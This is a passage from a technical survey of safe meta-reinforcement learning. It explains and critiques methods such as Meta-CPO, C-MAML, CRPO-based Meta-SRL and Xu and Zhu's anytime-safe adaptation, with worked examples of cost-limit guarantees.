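Using three random seeds for each algorithm, Cho and Sun compared Meta-CPO with three others: CPO without meta-learning, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which resembles CPO but has no cost limit, and a meta-learning version of TRPO. TRPO earned high rewards but far exceeded the cost limits, and CPO was unstable in the meta-test. Meta-CPO adapted quickly and settled within the limit, even in Car-Circle-Hazard, where the limit was halved and the other algorithms were unstable or stayed above it.

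The comparison supports combining meta-learning with a constrained update. It does not show that differentiating through the constrained step is worth the extra computation, because no baseline combines CPO in the inner loop with an outer gradient that takes less compute. The comparison also leaves out MAML with a penalty. Cho and Sun report learning curves averaged over runs, without a table of final costs, so a reader cannot tell how often individual tasks exceeded the cost limit.

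### C-MAML: limits on the starting policy as well

C-MAML's inner loop can use any constrained algorithm, and Daaboul and colleagues try both CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO. Its outer loop avoids the computationally demanding derivative by using first-order MAML, which treats the matrix $d\theta'/d\theta$ as the identity. In the worked example, this replaces $(3, 2.25)$ with $(3, 4)$, so the outer update no longer reflects that the budget cancels part of the gain.

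To make up for the lost information, Daaboul and colleagues add a second cost limit to the outer problem:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{r,i}(\pi_{\theta_i'})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{c,i}(\pi_{\theta_i'})\big] \le d, \qquad \mathbb{E}_i\big[J_{c,i}(\pi_\theta)\big] \le d.$$

The first limit applies to the adapted policies and the second to the meta-policy, before any adaptation. Training adjusts a separate multiplier for each limit. A *safety critic*, a network trained on data from all the tasks, estimates how much cost the meta-policy will incur from a given state. Daaboul and colleagues use one kind of cost and one budget for all tasks because different limits can conflict. They argue that many real limits are shared across tasks, such as a rule that a robot must not damage itself by twisting its joints too far.

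They tested C-MAML on a simulated point robot that must reach a goal among obstacles. Each task is a different layout. The harder environment has 106 layouts with ten hazards and ten fragile vases each, and the easier one has 107 layouts with about half as many obstacles. To isolate the value of the starting weights, Daaboul and colleagues adapted four different policies with the same Lagrangian algorithm:

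| Starting policy | Result in the harder environment, budget 5 |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Slower than C-MAML |
| Pretrained on the tasks with the Lagrangian algorithm | Faster than C-MAML, higher costs |
| MAML without constraints | Faster than C-MAML, higher costs |
| C-MAML | Costs close to the budget |

Daaboul and colleagues ran C-MAML with and without the extra limit on the meta-policy. Both versions sometimes exceeded the budget of 5 during adaptation, but the version with the limit and the safety critic stayed within it more consistently. With CPO in the inner loop, C-MAML kept to a budget of 10. In the easier environment, C-MAML's average cost was above the budget of 0.75 at first and came down to it only after ten adaptation steps.

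These results provide little evidence about performance on unfamiliar tasks. Daaboul and colleagues appear to have used the same layouts for meta-training and adaptation, whereas Cho and Sun tested on tasks outside the training ranges. The robot's physics also stayed the same throughout, so C-MAML had to adapt to new positions of goals and obstacles but not to, say, a change in friction.

### How an adapting agent can still exceed the limit

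The line search in CPO evaluates the shortened step using episodes from the old policy, without running the new one. If the predicted cost is too low, the agent may discover the error only by running the new policy and violating the limit. The danger is greatest in the first few updates on a new task, when the behaviour changes most and the agent has seen little of the task.

The cost estimate also depends on a small number of episodes. A policy that is safe in 90% of episodes but has 160 unsafe steps in each of the others has an expected cost of 16, well over a budget of 10. An agent that runs this policy for 20 episodes has about a 39% chance of seeing at most one unsafe episode, in which case it will estimate the cost at 8 or less. CPO would then treat the policy as feasible and might even let its cost rise to gain more reward. Rare, severe violations are therefore the hardest to control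 with these updates.

In the outer loop, both methods limit the average cost of the adapted policies across tasks. Adapted policies with costs of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 28 on five tasks have an average cost of 10, so they satisfy a shared budget of 10 even though one policy's cost is nearly three times that. C-MAML's separate limit on the meta-policy is also an average, so neither method ensures that the agent starts out safe on every task.

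If the initial policy is unsafe, CPO guarantees only that its updates will reduce the cost. In the example with a cost of 25 and a budget of 10, the agent runs one policy with a cost of 25 and another with a cost of 15 before it has one within the budget. Meta-CPO's guarantee therefore covers only the final policy, and it assumes an accurate estimate of the cost, a small approximation error and enough updates.

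Other work changed the inner algorithm or the form of the limit. *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which predates both methods, builds on CRPO, which takes a step to increase reward when costs are within their limits and a step to reduce costs when they are not. In 2025, Xu and Zhu proposed a method that requires the meta-policy to satisfy the limit on every task and replaces the inner optimization with a closed-form update. They used Meta-CPO and MAML with a penalty as baselines, and report up to 70% faster training and 50% faster testing.

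## What does a bound on average violation across tasks promise?

In 2023, Khattar and colleagues proved the first guarantee for safe meta-reinforcement learning. It bounds how much an agent exceeds its cost budgets on average over a series of tasks. The bound gets tighter as the agent trains longer on each task, and as the number of tasks grows, provided the tasks are similar. Their framework, CMDP-within-online, has two levels. A safe reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent on each task, and an online learning algorithm updates the starting policy and learning rate after each task for use in the next.

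### CRPO, the algorithm inside each task

Within each task, the agent runs constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), which Xu, Liang and Lan (2020) proposed for single tasks. At each update, the agent estimates the expected cost of its current policy. If the estimate is at most $d + \eta$, where $d$ is the budget and $\eta$ is a small tolerance, the agent adds the policy to a pool and takes an ordinary step to raise the reward. Otherwise, it ignores the reward and takes a step to reduce the cost. If the policy violates several limits, the agent may reduce any one of the costs that exceed them. After $M$ updates, CRPO returns a policy chosen at random from the pool.

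Suppose the budget is 25, the tolerance is 1, and five successive policies have costs of 31, 28, 25.5, 26.5 and 25.8. The agent reduces the cost after the first, second and fourth policies and raises the reward after the third and fifth. The pool then holds the policies with costs of 25.5 and 25.8, and CRPO returns either one with equal probability. Both exceed the budget by less than the tolerance.

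CRPO has no multiplier to tune and does not need to start from a feasible policy. It also switches between raising reward and lowering cost as soon as the policy crosses a limit. In the Lagrangian approach, the multiplier can stay high for many rounds after the policy is back within its limit, and the agent earns less reward during those rounds. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on Acrobot and on Cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, with two cost limits in each and ten random seeds. CRPO brought the costs down to their limits faster and then kept them almost exactly there. The Lagrangian method also ended with a policy that met the limits, but during training it tended to enforce them too strictly or too loosely.

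They also proved that both the lost reward and the excess cost of the returned policy shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many updates. In the best earlier result for a Lagrangian method with neural network policies, the excess cost shrank in proportion to $1/M^{1/4}$, so the same reduction would take 10,000 times as many updates.

### Why the starting policy matters

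The constant in front of $1/\sqrt{M}$ depends on where the agent starts, and this gives meta-learning something to improve. Let $\phi$ be the starting policy, $\pi^\ast$ the best feasible policy for the task and $\hat\pi$ the policy that CRPO returns. For rewards and costs between 0 and 1, and with exact estimates of the value of each action, Khattar and colleagues give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}[J_c(\hat\pi)] - d \;\le\; \frac{2}{\alpha M}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu^\ast}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\ast\,|\,\phi)\big] + \frac{4\alpha\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

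The same expression bounds the lost reward, $J_r(\pi^\ast) - \mathbb{E}[J_r(\hat\pi)]$. Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\nu^\ast$ describes how often the optimal policy visits each state. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how poorly $\phi$ anticipates the choices of $\pi^\ast$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\ast\,|\,\phi) = \sum_a \pi^\ast(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi^\ast(a\mid s)}{\phi(a\mid s)}.$$

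If the optimal policy always moves right and the starting policy chooses among four directions at random, the divergence is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the starting policy already moves right with probability 0.9, it is about 0.11.

On a Frozen Lake grid with 16 states and 4 actions, at $\gamma = 0.9$ and with the best learning rate, the random start needs about 2.8 million updates to bring the bound down to 1, while the better start needs about 216,000, roughly a thirteenth as many. Both figures are worst cases, and CRPO usually learns much faster.

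The right-hand side of the bound is also the smallest tolerance $\eta$ for which the proof guarantees a nonempty pool. A better starting policy therefore lets the designer set a stricter tolerance and still be sure that CRPO will have a policy to return.

If the starting policy gives zero probability to an action that the optimal policy takes, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. The optimal actions are unknown in advance, so Khattar and colleagues require the starting policy to give every action at least some fixed probability in every state. This helps exploration but conflicts with stricter kinds of safety. With a minimum of 0.01, an agent beside a hole in the ice would, before its policy changes, step into it on average at least once in every 100 visits.

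### Choosing the start from earlier tasks

In the CMDP-within-online framework, tasks $1, \dots, T$ arrive one at a time, and the agent makes $M$ updates on each. After task $i$, the online learner treats the divergence term from the bound as a loss for the starting policy,

$$f_i(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_i^\ast}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i^\ast\,|\,\phi)\big],$$

and takes a gradient step that lowers it. The result is the starting policy for task $i+1$.

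The initial policy with the lowest total loss is, in each state, a weighted average of the optimal policies for the tasks so far. A task gets more weight in states that its optimal policy visits often. Suppose the optimal policies for two tasks turn right in some state and each visit it with frequency 0.2, while the optimal policy for a third task turns left there and visits it with frequency 0.05. The best initial policy turns right with probability $0.4/0.45 \approx 0.89$, whereas a plain average of the three policies would give 0.67. The third task's optimal policy seldom visits this state, so a poor initial policy there adds little to that task's loss.

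Khattar and colleagues judge the whole series of tasks by two averages. The task-averaged optimality gap measures lost reward, and the task-averaged constraint violation measures excess cost:

$$\bar R_r = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big(J_{r,i}(\pi_i^\ast) - \mathbb{E}[J_{r,i}(\hat\pi_i)]\Big), \qquad \bar R_c = \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T\Big(\mathbb{E}[J_{c,i}(\hat\pi_i)] - d_i\Big).$$

How small these averages can get depends on task similarity, which they define as

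$$D^{\ast 2} = \min_\phi \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\nu_i^\ast}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i^\ast\,|\,\phi)\big].$$

This is the average divergence that remains with the best single starting policy. Despite the name, a larger $D^\ast$ means that the tasks are less alike. If every task has the same optimal policy, $D^{\ast 2}$ is 0. Suppose there is only one state, and the best action is a right turn in nine tasks out of ten and a left turn in the tenth. Then $D^{\ast 2}$ is about 0.33, and with an even split it is about 0.69. The definition compares only the tasks' optimal policies, so two robots with different masses count as identical tasks if the same policy is best for both. A single new hole in the ice can make two otherwise identical grids count as very different.

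If the learner finds out each task's optimal policy afterwards and knows $D^\ast$ in advance, both averages satisfy

$$\bar R_r,\ \bar R_c \;\le\; O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{T} + D^{\ast 2}}\right).$$

The $O$ notation omits constants that depend on the number of states and actions, the discount factor and the minimum action probability. The $\log T/T$ term arises because a good starting policy has to be learned as the tasks come in, and it goes to zero as $T$ grows. The $D^{\ast 2}$ term remains because no single starting policy suits every task.

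Ignoring constants, increasing the number of tasks from 10 to 1,000 cuts the bound by 83% if the tasks are identical, but by only about 23% if $D^{\ast 2} = 0.33$. In the second case, adding tasks beyond 1,000 hardly helps. Only more updates on each task can reduce the bound much further, and halving it takes four times as many updates.

### When the learner has only estimates

In practice, a learner never finds out the optimal policy. After each task it has the policy that CRPO returned, which may still be poor, and the episodes recorded during training. Khattar and colleagues use the returned policy in place of the optimal one and estimate how often it visits each state. They do this with DualDICE, which can work with episodes from many different policies, such as the ones CRPO runs while it learns.

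The substitution adds three errors. The returned policy chooses different actions from the optimal policy, it visits different states, and DualDICE estimates those visits imperfectly. If $\mathcal{E}_T$ is the sum of the errors over all tasks, the bound becomes

$$\bar R_r,\ \bar R_c \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat D^{\ast 2} + 1/\sqrt T + \mathcal{E}_T/T}{M}}\,\right),$$

where $\hat D^\ast$ measures similarity between the returned policies. Extra tasks now help more slowly. At $T = 10{,}000$, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.01, about eleven times $\log T/T$. The term $\mathcal{E}_T/T$ is the average error per task, and more tasks do not reduce it if each one contributes an error of similar size. More updates per task do, since they bring the returned policy closer to the optimal one, but the proof gives no explicit rate for this improvement. It shows only that part of the error follows some increasing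 function of $1/\sqrt M$.

The learning rate in this result depends on information from all $T$ tasks, which an agent in the middle of the series doesn't have. Khattar and colleagues therefore add a second online learner that adjusts the learning rate after each task. They also compare the agent with a sequence of starting policies instead of a single fixed one, which suits tasks that drift over time.

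They report a faster rate, $1/M^{3/4}$, for this version. However, their single-task bound with estimated action values contains a term of order $1/\sqrt M$ that does not depend on the starting policy or the learning rate, so the overall bound seems to improve no faster than before.

### Tasks that cancel each other out

The task-averaged violation counts unused budget as negative. Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 25 in each of two buildings, and its final policies incur costs of 40 in a hospital and 5 in a warehouse. The excesses are 15 and −20, so the average is −2.5, which shows no violation even though the robot is 60% over budget in the hospital. If the cost measures collisions, having fewer in the warehouse does not make people in the hospital safer.

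Research on single tasks had already identified this problem across episodes. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes a sum of violations that allows "error cancellations" from one that counts only the positive part of each violation. In the delivery example, counting only positive parts gives an average violation of $(15 + 0)/2 = 7.5$. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that behaviour that relies on cancellation is not safe in practice. Their Lagrangian algorithm has a total violation over $K$ episodes that grows only as $\sqrt K$, even when violations cannot cancel.

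The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between algorithms. In the experiments of *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), a standard Lagrangian algorithm swung between safe and unsafe policies. It scored better than a modified, steadier algorithm when violations could cancel, and worse when they could not.

Khattar and colleagues prove a somewhat stronger claim than their definition requires. They bound the excess on each task by a nonnegative quantity and then average these quantities, so the result also limits the average of the positive parts. In the delivery example, their proof could never give a bound below 7.5, even though the signed average is −2.5. The theorem therefore does not depend on cancellation, but an experiment that reported only the signed average could still hide violations on some tasks if costs on others were below the limit.

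Even when tasks under budget can't offset those over it, a bound on the average only weakly limits the violation on any one task. If the average excess across 100 tasks is at most 1, a single task may be 100 over budget as long as the others are all within theirs. The task most at risk is one whose optimal policy is unlike the others', because the shared starting policy suits it worst and its own bound is therefore the loosest.

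Both averages also cover only the policies that CRPO returns. In the earlier example with a budget of 25, the agent ran policies with costs of 31, 28 and 26.5 that never entered the pool. The five policies it ran were 2.36 over budget on average, whereas the returned policy is expected to be 0.65 over. With a poor start and hundreds of updates, the difference could be far larger. CRPO corrects a policy only after finding that its cost is too high, so it relies on violations to stay near the limit. The guarantee suits an agent that trains in a simulator and then uses the returned policy in the real world. It offers little protection if the agent trains on a real machine.

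### What the experiments measured

Khattar and colleagues tested their method, Meta-SRL, in four simulated environments, each with a set of similar tasks and a set of less similar ones.

| Environment | Tasks | Similar tasks | Less similar tasks | Updates on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 4 × 4 grid | 10 | Grids differ from the first by one tile | Each tile is ice with probability 0.3–0.7 | 8 |
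| Acrobot | 50 | Noise of variance 0.1 in link masses and centres of gravity | Noise of variance 0.3 | 5 |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | Target speed 0.35–0.65 m/s | Target speed 0–1 m/s | 10 |
| Humanoid | 250 | Walking direction −45° to 45° | Walking direction −45° to 45° | 10 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent earned a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and incurred a cost of 1 for falling into a hole, and the cost budget was 0.3. If a fall ends the episode, a policy can meet this budget and still fall in 30% of episodes. The other costs penalized swinging a link of the Acrobot in a forbidden direction, moving the cheetah's head away from a set height, and holding the humanoid's arms at the wrong angles. For the humanoid, the paper lists the same range of directions for both sets of tasks, so it is unclear how the two sets differed.

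Every method used CRPO on the test task and was run ten times. The baselines started from random weights, the policy for one earlier task, the average of the policies learned on all earlier tasks, or a running average updated as tasks arrived. On the less similar tasks, Meta-SRL reached high rewards and met the cost limits sooner than any baseline. The policy from one earlier task also earned high rewards on Acrobot and Half-Cheetah, but it did not meet the limits within the few updates allowed. On similar tasks in Frozen Lake and Acrobot, both that policy and the running average did about as well as Meta-SRL, as the theory would suggest when one policy nearly fits every task. The simple average of all earlier policies did poorly even on these similar tasks, possibly because the learned policies interfered with one another.

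These results are evidence that Meta-SRL finds good starting points, but they do not test the bound. The curves plot learning on a test task and compare its costs with an average of the cost limits, so they do not show how violations were spread across a series of tasks. Meta-SRL also adapted its learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the starting policy.

The theory is also far from the conditions of the experiments. With eight updates in the Frozen Lake example above, the bound is about 164 even from the better start, well above the maximum possible total discounted cost of 10. The proof doesn't apply directly to the cheetah and the humanoid, because it assumes a finite number of states and actions.

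Later work replaced the average with requirements for each task. Cho and Sun required the final policy to be feasible. In 2025, Xu and Zhu, and separately Yuan and colleagues, applied the limit throughout adaptation. Xu and Zhu report the highest cost on any test task, so low costs on other tasks cannot offset it. They also include a baseline that combines meta-learning with CRPO.

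## Can every step of adaptation stay within the limit?

CRPO keeps an agent near its cost limit by letting it cross the limit and then correcting it. In 2025, Xu and Zhu presented a method designed for anytime safety, which means that every policy the agent runs on a new task stays within the limit. Meta-training finds a meta-policy that is feasible on every task. On a new task, an adaptation rule turns each feasible policy into another feasible policy that earns at least as much reward.

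### One step of adaptation

At each step, the agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ on the new task and works out a cost advantage $A_{c_i}(s,a)$, as in CPO, for each cost $i$, since a task may have several costs with separate budgets $d_i$. It also works out a reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$, which makes the same comparison for reward. The next policy solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] - \lambda\,D(\pi\,|\,\pi_k)$$

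$$\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_{c_i}(s,a)\big] + \lambda_i\,D(\pi\,|\,\pi_k) \le d_i + \delta_i .$$

Here $D(\pi\,|\,\pi_k)$ is the KL divergence between the new and old action probabilities, averaged over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. The first two terms of the constraint are the same cost prediction that CPO uses. The third term adds a margin that grows as the new policy moves away from the old one, because the prediction becomes less reliable. The designer sets the slack $\delta_i$ to zero for strict safety.

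CPO solves an approximate version of its problem in the space of network weights. Xu and Zhu solve theirs exactly, with the formula

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(f_k(s,a) + \frac{1}{\eta}\Big[A_r(s,a) - \sum_i u_i\,A_{c_i}(s,a)\Big]\Big), \qquad \eta = \lambda + (1-\gamma)\sum_i u_i\lambda_i .$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent rescales these values so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The score $f_k(s,a)$ comes from the current policy, and if the exponent contained nothing else, the policy would not change. The reward advantage makes high-reward actions more likely, while the cost advantages make high-cost actions less likely, with each multiplier $u_i$ setting the weight of its cost. $\eta$ controls the size of the change and rises with the multipliers, so the agent makes smaller changes when a limit restricts it.

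Suppose a robot moves either fast or slowly at each step. A fast step has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a slow step has a reward of 1 and no cost. The discount factor is 0.9 and the current policy moves fast with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 2, under a budget of 3. The reward and cost advantages are both 0.8 for a fast step and −0.2 for a slow one. Let $\lambda = 0.5$, let the surcharge weight be 10, and allow no slack. If the robot ignored the cost ($u = 0$), the formula would raise the probability of moving fast to 0.65 and the expected cost to 6.5. At $u = 1$, the two advantages cancel and the policy does not change. The right value of $u$ is about 0.54, which raises the probability to 0.28 and the expected cost to 2.81. Adding the surcharge of 0.19 brings the total to the budget of 3.

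Xu and Zhu find the multipliers with the dual method. In outline, the agent tries a set of multipliers, computes the policy that the formula gives, and compares the left side of each constraint with its limit. It raises the multiplier if the left side is above the limit and lowers it, to zero if necessary, if the left side is below. The agent searches over only one number per cost, however many weights the policy network has, and it needs no new episodes because all the quantities come from $\pi_k$.

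The formula is exact when the policy is a table with separate probabilities for each state. Xu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Universal Policy Adaptation*, use a similar update without costs. For neural networks, they adjust the weights to maximize the same kind of objective. The trained network only approximates the exact solution, so a proof about that solution applies to the network only as far as the approximation is good.

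### Why a safe policy leads to another safe policy

The problem always has a solution if $\pi_k$ is feasible, since the agent can leave its policy unchanged. The average advantage and the divergence are then both zero, so the constraint reduces to $J_{c_i}(\pi_k) \le d_i$, which $\pi_k$ already satisfies.

Second, the surcharge is large enough to cover the worst possible error in the cost prediction. With no slack, this gives

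$$J_{c_i}(\pi_{k+1}) \;\le\; J_{c_i}(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{c_i}\big] + \lambda_i\,D(\pi_{k+1}\,|\,\pi_k) \;\le\; d_i .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ likewise keeps the reward from falling. Leaving the policy unchanged gives an objective value of zero, so the policy that maximizes the objective scores at least zero, and its true reward is no lower than before.

The new policy is therefore feasible, and the next step can start from it. In the example, a second step raises the robot's cost from 2.81 to about 2.99, still below 3. Over the two steps, its expected reward rises from 12 to 12.8 and then to 12.99, close to the highest feasible value of 13. CPO's guarantee, by contrast, allows each new policy to exceed the budget by an amount that depends on the prediction error.

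The price is small steps. For the theorem, Xu and Zhu set

$$\lambda = \frac{2\gamma\alpha A^{\max}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{2\gamma\alpha A^{\max}_{c_i}}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A^{\max}$ and $A^{\max}_{c_i}$ bound the size of the advantages and $\alpha$ is a further constant from the analysis. If $\alpha = 1$, the robot in the example needs $\lambda = 14.4$ and a surcharge weight of 144. Its first step then raises the probability of moving fast only from 0.20 to 0.21, and it takes seven steps to pass the cost that it reached in one step before. A designer can choose smaller penalties, but the proof then no longer applies.

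### Training a meta-policy that is safe on every task

All of this depends on a feasible first policy. Meta-training therefore solves

$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_{r,\tau}(\pi_\phi^{\tau})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i,\tau}(\pi_\phi) \le d_{i,\tau} + \delta_i \;\text{ for every cost } i \text{ and every task } \tau,$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the meta-policy and $\pi_\phi^\tau$ is the policy one adaptation step later on task $\tau$. The objective rewards a meta-policy for what it becomes, as in MAML, but the constraint applies to the meta-policy itself. Meta-CPO and C-MAML limit only averages across tasks, whereas here a single task over its budget breaks the constraint.

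The formula also reduces the computation needed for training. MAML's inner update contains a gradient, so differentiating through it produces second derivatives of the reward, which form the Hessian, a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. Xu and Zhu's adapted policy depends on scores and advantages instead of gradients, so they can train the meta-policy without a Hessian. Meta-CPO, by contrast, has to differentiate the conditions that define each constrained step.

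### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem compares the adapted policies with the best policies for each task, so it needs a measure of how much those best policies differ. In their 2024 paper, Xu and Zhu define the variance of a task distribution as

$$\mathcal{V}ar = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[D_\tau^2(\pi, \pi^\ast_\tau)\big].$$

This is the average squared distance from the tasks' optimal policies $\pi^\ast_\tau$ to the single policy closest to them. The squared distance can be a KL divergence, averaged over the states the shared policy visits. Khattar and colleagues' task similarity is almost the same quantity, but it weights states by how often the optimal policies visit them.

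The safe version uses two measures. The first, $\mathcal{V}ar^{\epsilon}$, is an average like the one above and appears in the reward guarantee. The second, $\mathcal{R}$, appears in the cost guarantee, which must hold on every task, so an average is not enough. Defining $\mathcal{R}$ as the largest squared distance from the shared policy to any task's optimal policy fits the proof. In the earlier example with right turns in nine tasks out of ten, the average measure is 0.33 and the worst-case measure is 0.69, which the shared policy achieves by turning each way half the time.

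Let $K_i = 4\gamma\alpha A^{\max}_{c_i}/(1-\gamma)^2$, and let $K_r$ be the same expression with $A^{\max}$. The designer picks a level of caution $\epsilon$ between 0 and $K_i\mathcal{R}$ and sets the slack to $\delta_i = K_i\mathcal{R} - \epsilon$. If $\phi^\ast$ solves the meta-training problem exactly, Xu and Zhu prove that one step of adaptation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_{r,\tau}(\pi_{\phi^\ast}^{\tau})\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[J_{r,\tau}(\pi^{\tau}_{\ast,\epsilon})\big] - K_r\,\mathcal{V}ar^{\epsilon}, \qquad J_{c_i,\tau}(\pi_{\phi^\ast}^{\tau}) - d_{i,\tau} \le K_i\mathcal{R} - \epsilon \;\text{ for every } \tau .$$

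The policy $\pi^{\tau}_{\ast,\epsilon}$ earns the highest reward possible on task $\tau$ under a reduced budget of $d_{i,\tau} - \epsilon$. Caution and slack always add up to $K_i\mathcal{R}$, so more of one means less of the other. Suppose the budget is 10 and $K_i\mathcal{R}$ is 4:

| Caution $\epsilon$ | Highest cost the theorem allows | Budget of the policy used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
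| 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 9 |
| 0 | 14 | 10 |

The paper's title includes both near-optimality and anytime safety, but the theorem does not guarantee the strongest form of both at once. At the strict end, no adapted policy exceeds the budget, but the reward guarantee is relative to a more cautious policy. At the other end, the guarantee is relative to the true optimum, but the cost may exceed the budget by up to $K_i\mathcal{R}$.

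The constants are large. At $\gamma = 0.9$,

$$\frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{3.6}{0.01} = 360,$$

and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 39,600. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.9$ cannot exceed 10. With $\alpha A^{\max}_{c_i} = 1$, the allowed violation is below 10 only if $\mathcal{R}$ is below about 0.028. A shared policy would then have to choose each task's best action about 97% of the time before any adaptation, which leaves little to adapt.

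The strict end has a similar difficulty. If $K_i\mathcal{R}$ is larger than the budget, the comparison policy would need a negative cost, so no such policy exists and the reward guarantee is vacuous. The safety guarantee still holds because it comes from the single-step argument and does not depend on how much the tasks differ. It requires only that the meta-policy is feasible on all tasks and that the advantages on the new task are correct.

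### One policy for every task

Ni and Kamgarpour make the same assumption and state it as a simultaneous Slater condition, which requires a single policy that is feasible on every task in the family, with a safety margin of at least some fixed $\xi > 0$. Their example is autonomous driving, where the condition holds if one policy avoids all collisions in every task.

The assumption is easy to meet when doing nothing is safe. A wheeled robot with a hidden speed limit can stand still, which incurs no cost whatever the speed limit is and leaves the whole budget as a margin. The assumption is also easy to meet when the tasks can be ordered by difficulty. In Ni and Kamgarpour's grid world, tasks differ only in how often the agent slips, and any policy feasible at the highest slip rate is feasible at all the lower ones.

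An aircraft in flight cannot stop while it adapts to a new task. Suppose a plane with ice on its wings stalls below 70 metres per second, while the same plane with a damaged wing breaks up above 60. Each task has a safe policy, but no speed is safe in both. If the policy's state input does not distinguish ice from damage, the meta-policy cannot match its speed to the task, so the method has no safe initial policy. More training does not help, and the designer would have to add a sensor that tells the tasks apart or split the tasks into families, each with one policy that is safe for all its tasks.

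Even when a common safe policy exists, the strictest task determines how cautious the meta-policy must be. If one robot in 10,000 has a speed limit of 0.2, the meta-policy must hold all of them to nearly that speed. The constraint covers every task, but a training algorithm can check only the tasks it samples. A sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the strict one, and the resulting meta-policy could then break the limit on its first run on that task.

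### Knowing the advantages on the new task

The formula also requires the correct advantages for the new task, including those of actions that the current policy rarely takes. Ni and Kamgarpour object that Xu and Zhu's guarantees assume the test task is known. An agent that knew the task's dynamics, rewards and costs could calculate the advantages without acting, but on an unknown task it has to estimate them from its own episodes.

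Estimation errors can make a policy unsafe during adaptation. Suppose the robot in the earlier example underestimates the cost of a fast step as 0.5 instead of 1. This could easily happen if costs vary from step to step, since a 20-step episode contains only about four fast steps. The robot then estimates its current cost as 1, which leaves a margin of 2 within the budget of 3. With the original penalties, the formula raises the probability of moving fast to about 0.40. The robot predicts that this will keep it within the budget, but the true cost is 3.97.

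The objection concerns the guarantee more than the algorithm, which can run on estimates. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortes, 2025) gives a guarantee based on estimates for a single task. If the agent runs enough episodes before each update, updating a safe policy produces another safe policy with at least a chosen probability. The paper gives an explicit bound on the number of episodes needed. This guarantee is weaker because the risk accumulates over updates. If each of 15 updates is safe with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the whole sequence is safe with probability of about 0.86. The guarantee also requires more data, which meta-learning is meant to reduce the need for.

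Li and colleagues credit the method with an anytime guarantee but consider adapting by updating the policy's parameters inefficient. Such updates typically require fresh data from the current policy and represent uncertainty about the task only indirectly. Xu and Zhu (2024) concede that methods which recognize the task from its history usually earn more reward when data are scarce and tasks vary widely. They argue that updating the policy is more robust because it can improve a policy even on tasks outside the training distribution. For the safe version, this advantage does not extend to cost, because the proof requires a feasible starting policy and the meta-policy may exceed the limit on an unfamiliar task.

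### The experiments

Xu and Zhu tested the method in six simulated environments and compared it with Meta-CPO, MAML with a penalty and Meta-CRPO. Three of the environments involve walking or running robots (Half-Cheetah, Humanoid and Hopper), and the other three are collision-avoidance tasks (Car-Circle, Point-Button and Point-Circle).

For Half-Cheetah and Point-Circle, Xu and Zhu plot the average reward across test tasks and the highest cost on any of them over about 15 adaptation steps. The choice of method affects the highest cost far more on Point-Circle, where it ranges from about 5 to 25, than on Half-Cheetah, where it ranges from roughly 9.5 to 12.5. They report that their method strictly complies with the limits and earns higher rewards than the baselines. Since the agent had to learn about each test task from simulated episodes, the results suggest that the method can work with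 estimated advantages, at least on these tasks.

Their speed-ups reach 70% in training and 50% in testing. If these are reductions in time, the slowest baselines took about 3.3 times as long to train and twice as long to test. The training figures are times per iteration, so they measure the computation each update takes, not the number of updates a method needs. Ni and Kamgarpour have since used the method as a baseline.

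## What does safety cost in data when the new task is unknown?

An agent that does not know its task needs episodes to learn what is safe. Ni and Kamgarpour (ICML 2026) prove how much experience this takes for an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps every policy within the cost limit. Like the Xu–Zhu method, the algorithm relies on one policy that is feasible on every task, but it does not need to know the advantages on the new task. Meta-training also produces a library of policies, each close to optimal for one representative task. The agent starts with the safe policy and gradually mixes in a policy from the library, while checking that rewards and costs match the values predicted in the simulator.

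### How much can a policy's cost change between similar tasks?

The library is useful only if a policy performs similarly on similar tasks. Ni and Kamgarpour define the distance between two tasks as the largest of four differences:

$$d=\max\{\Delta_{\text{reward}},\ \Delta_{\text{cost}},\ \Delta_{\text{start}},\ \Delta_{\text{next}}\}.$$

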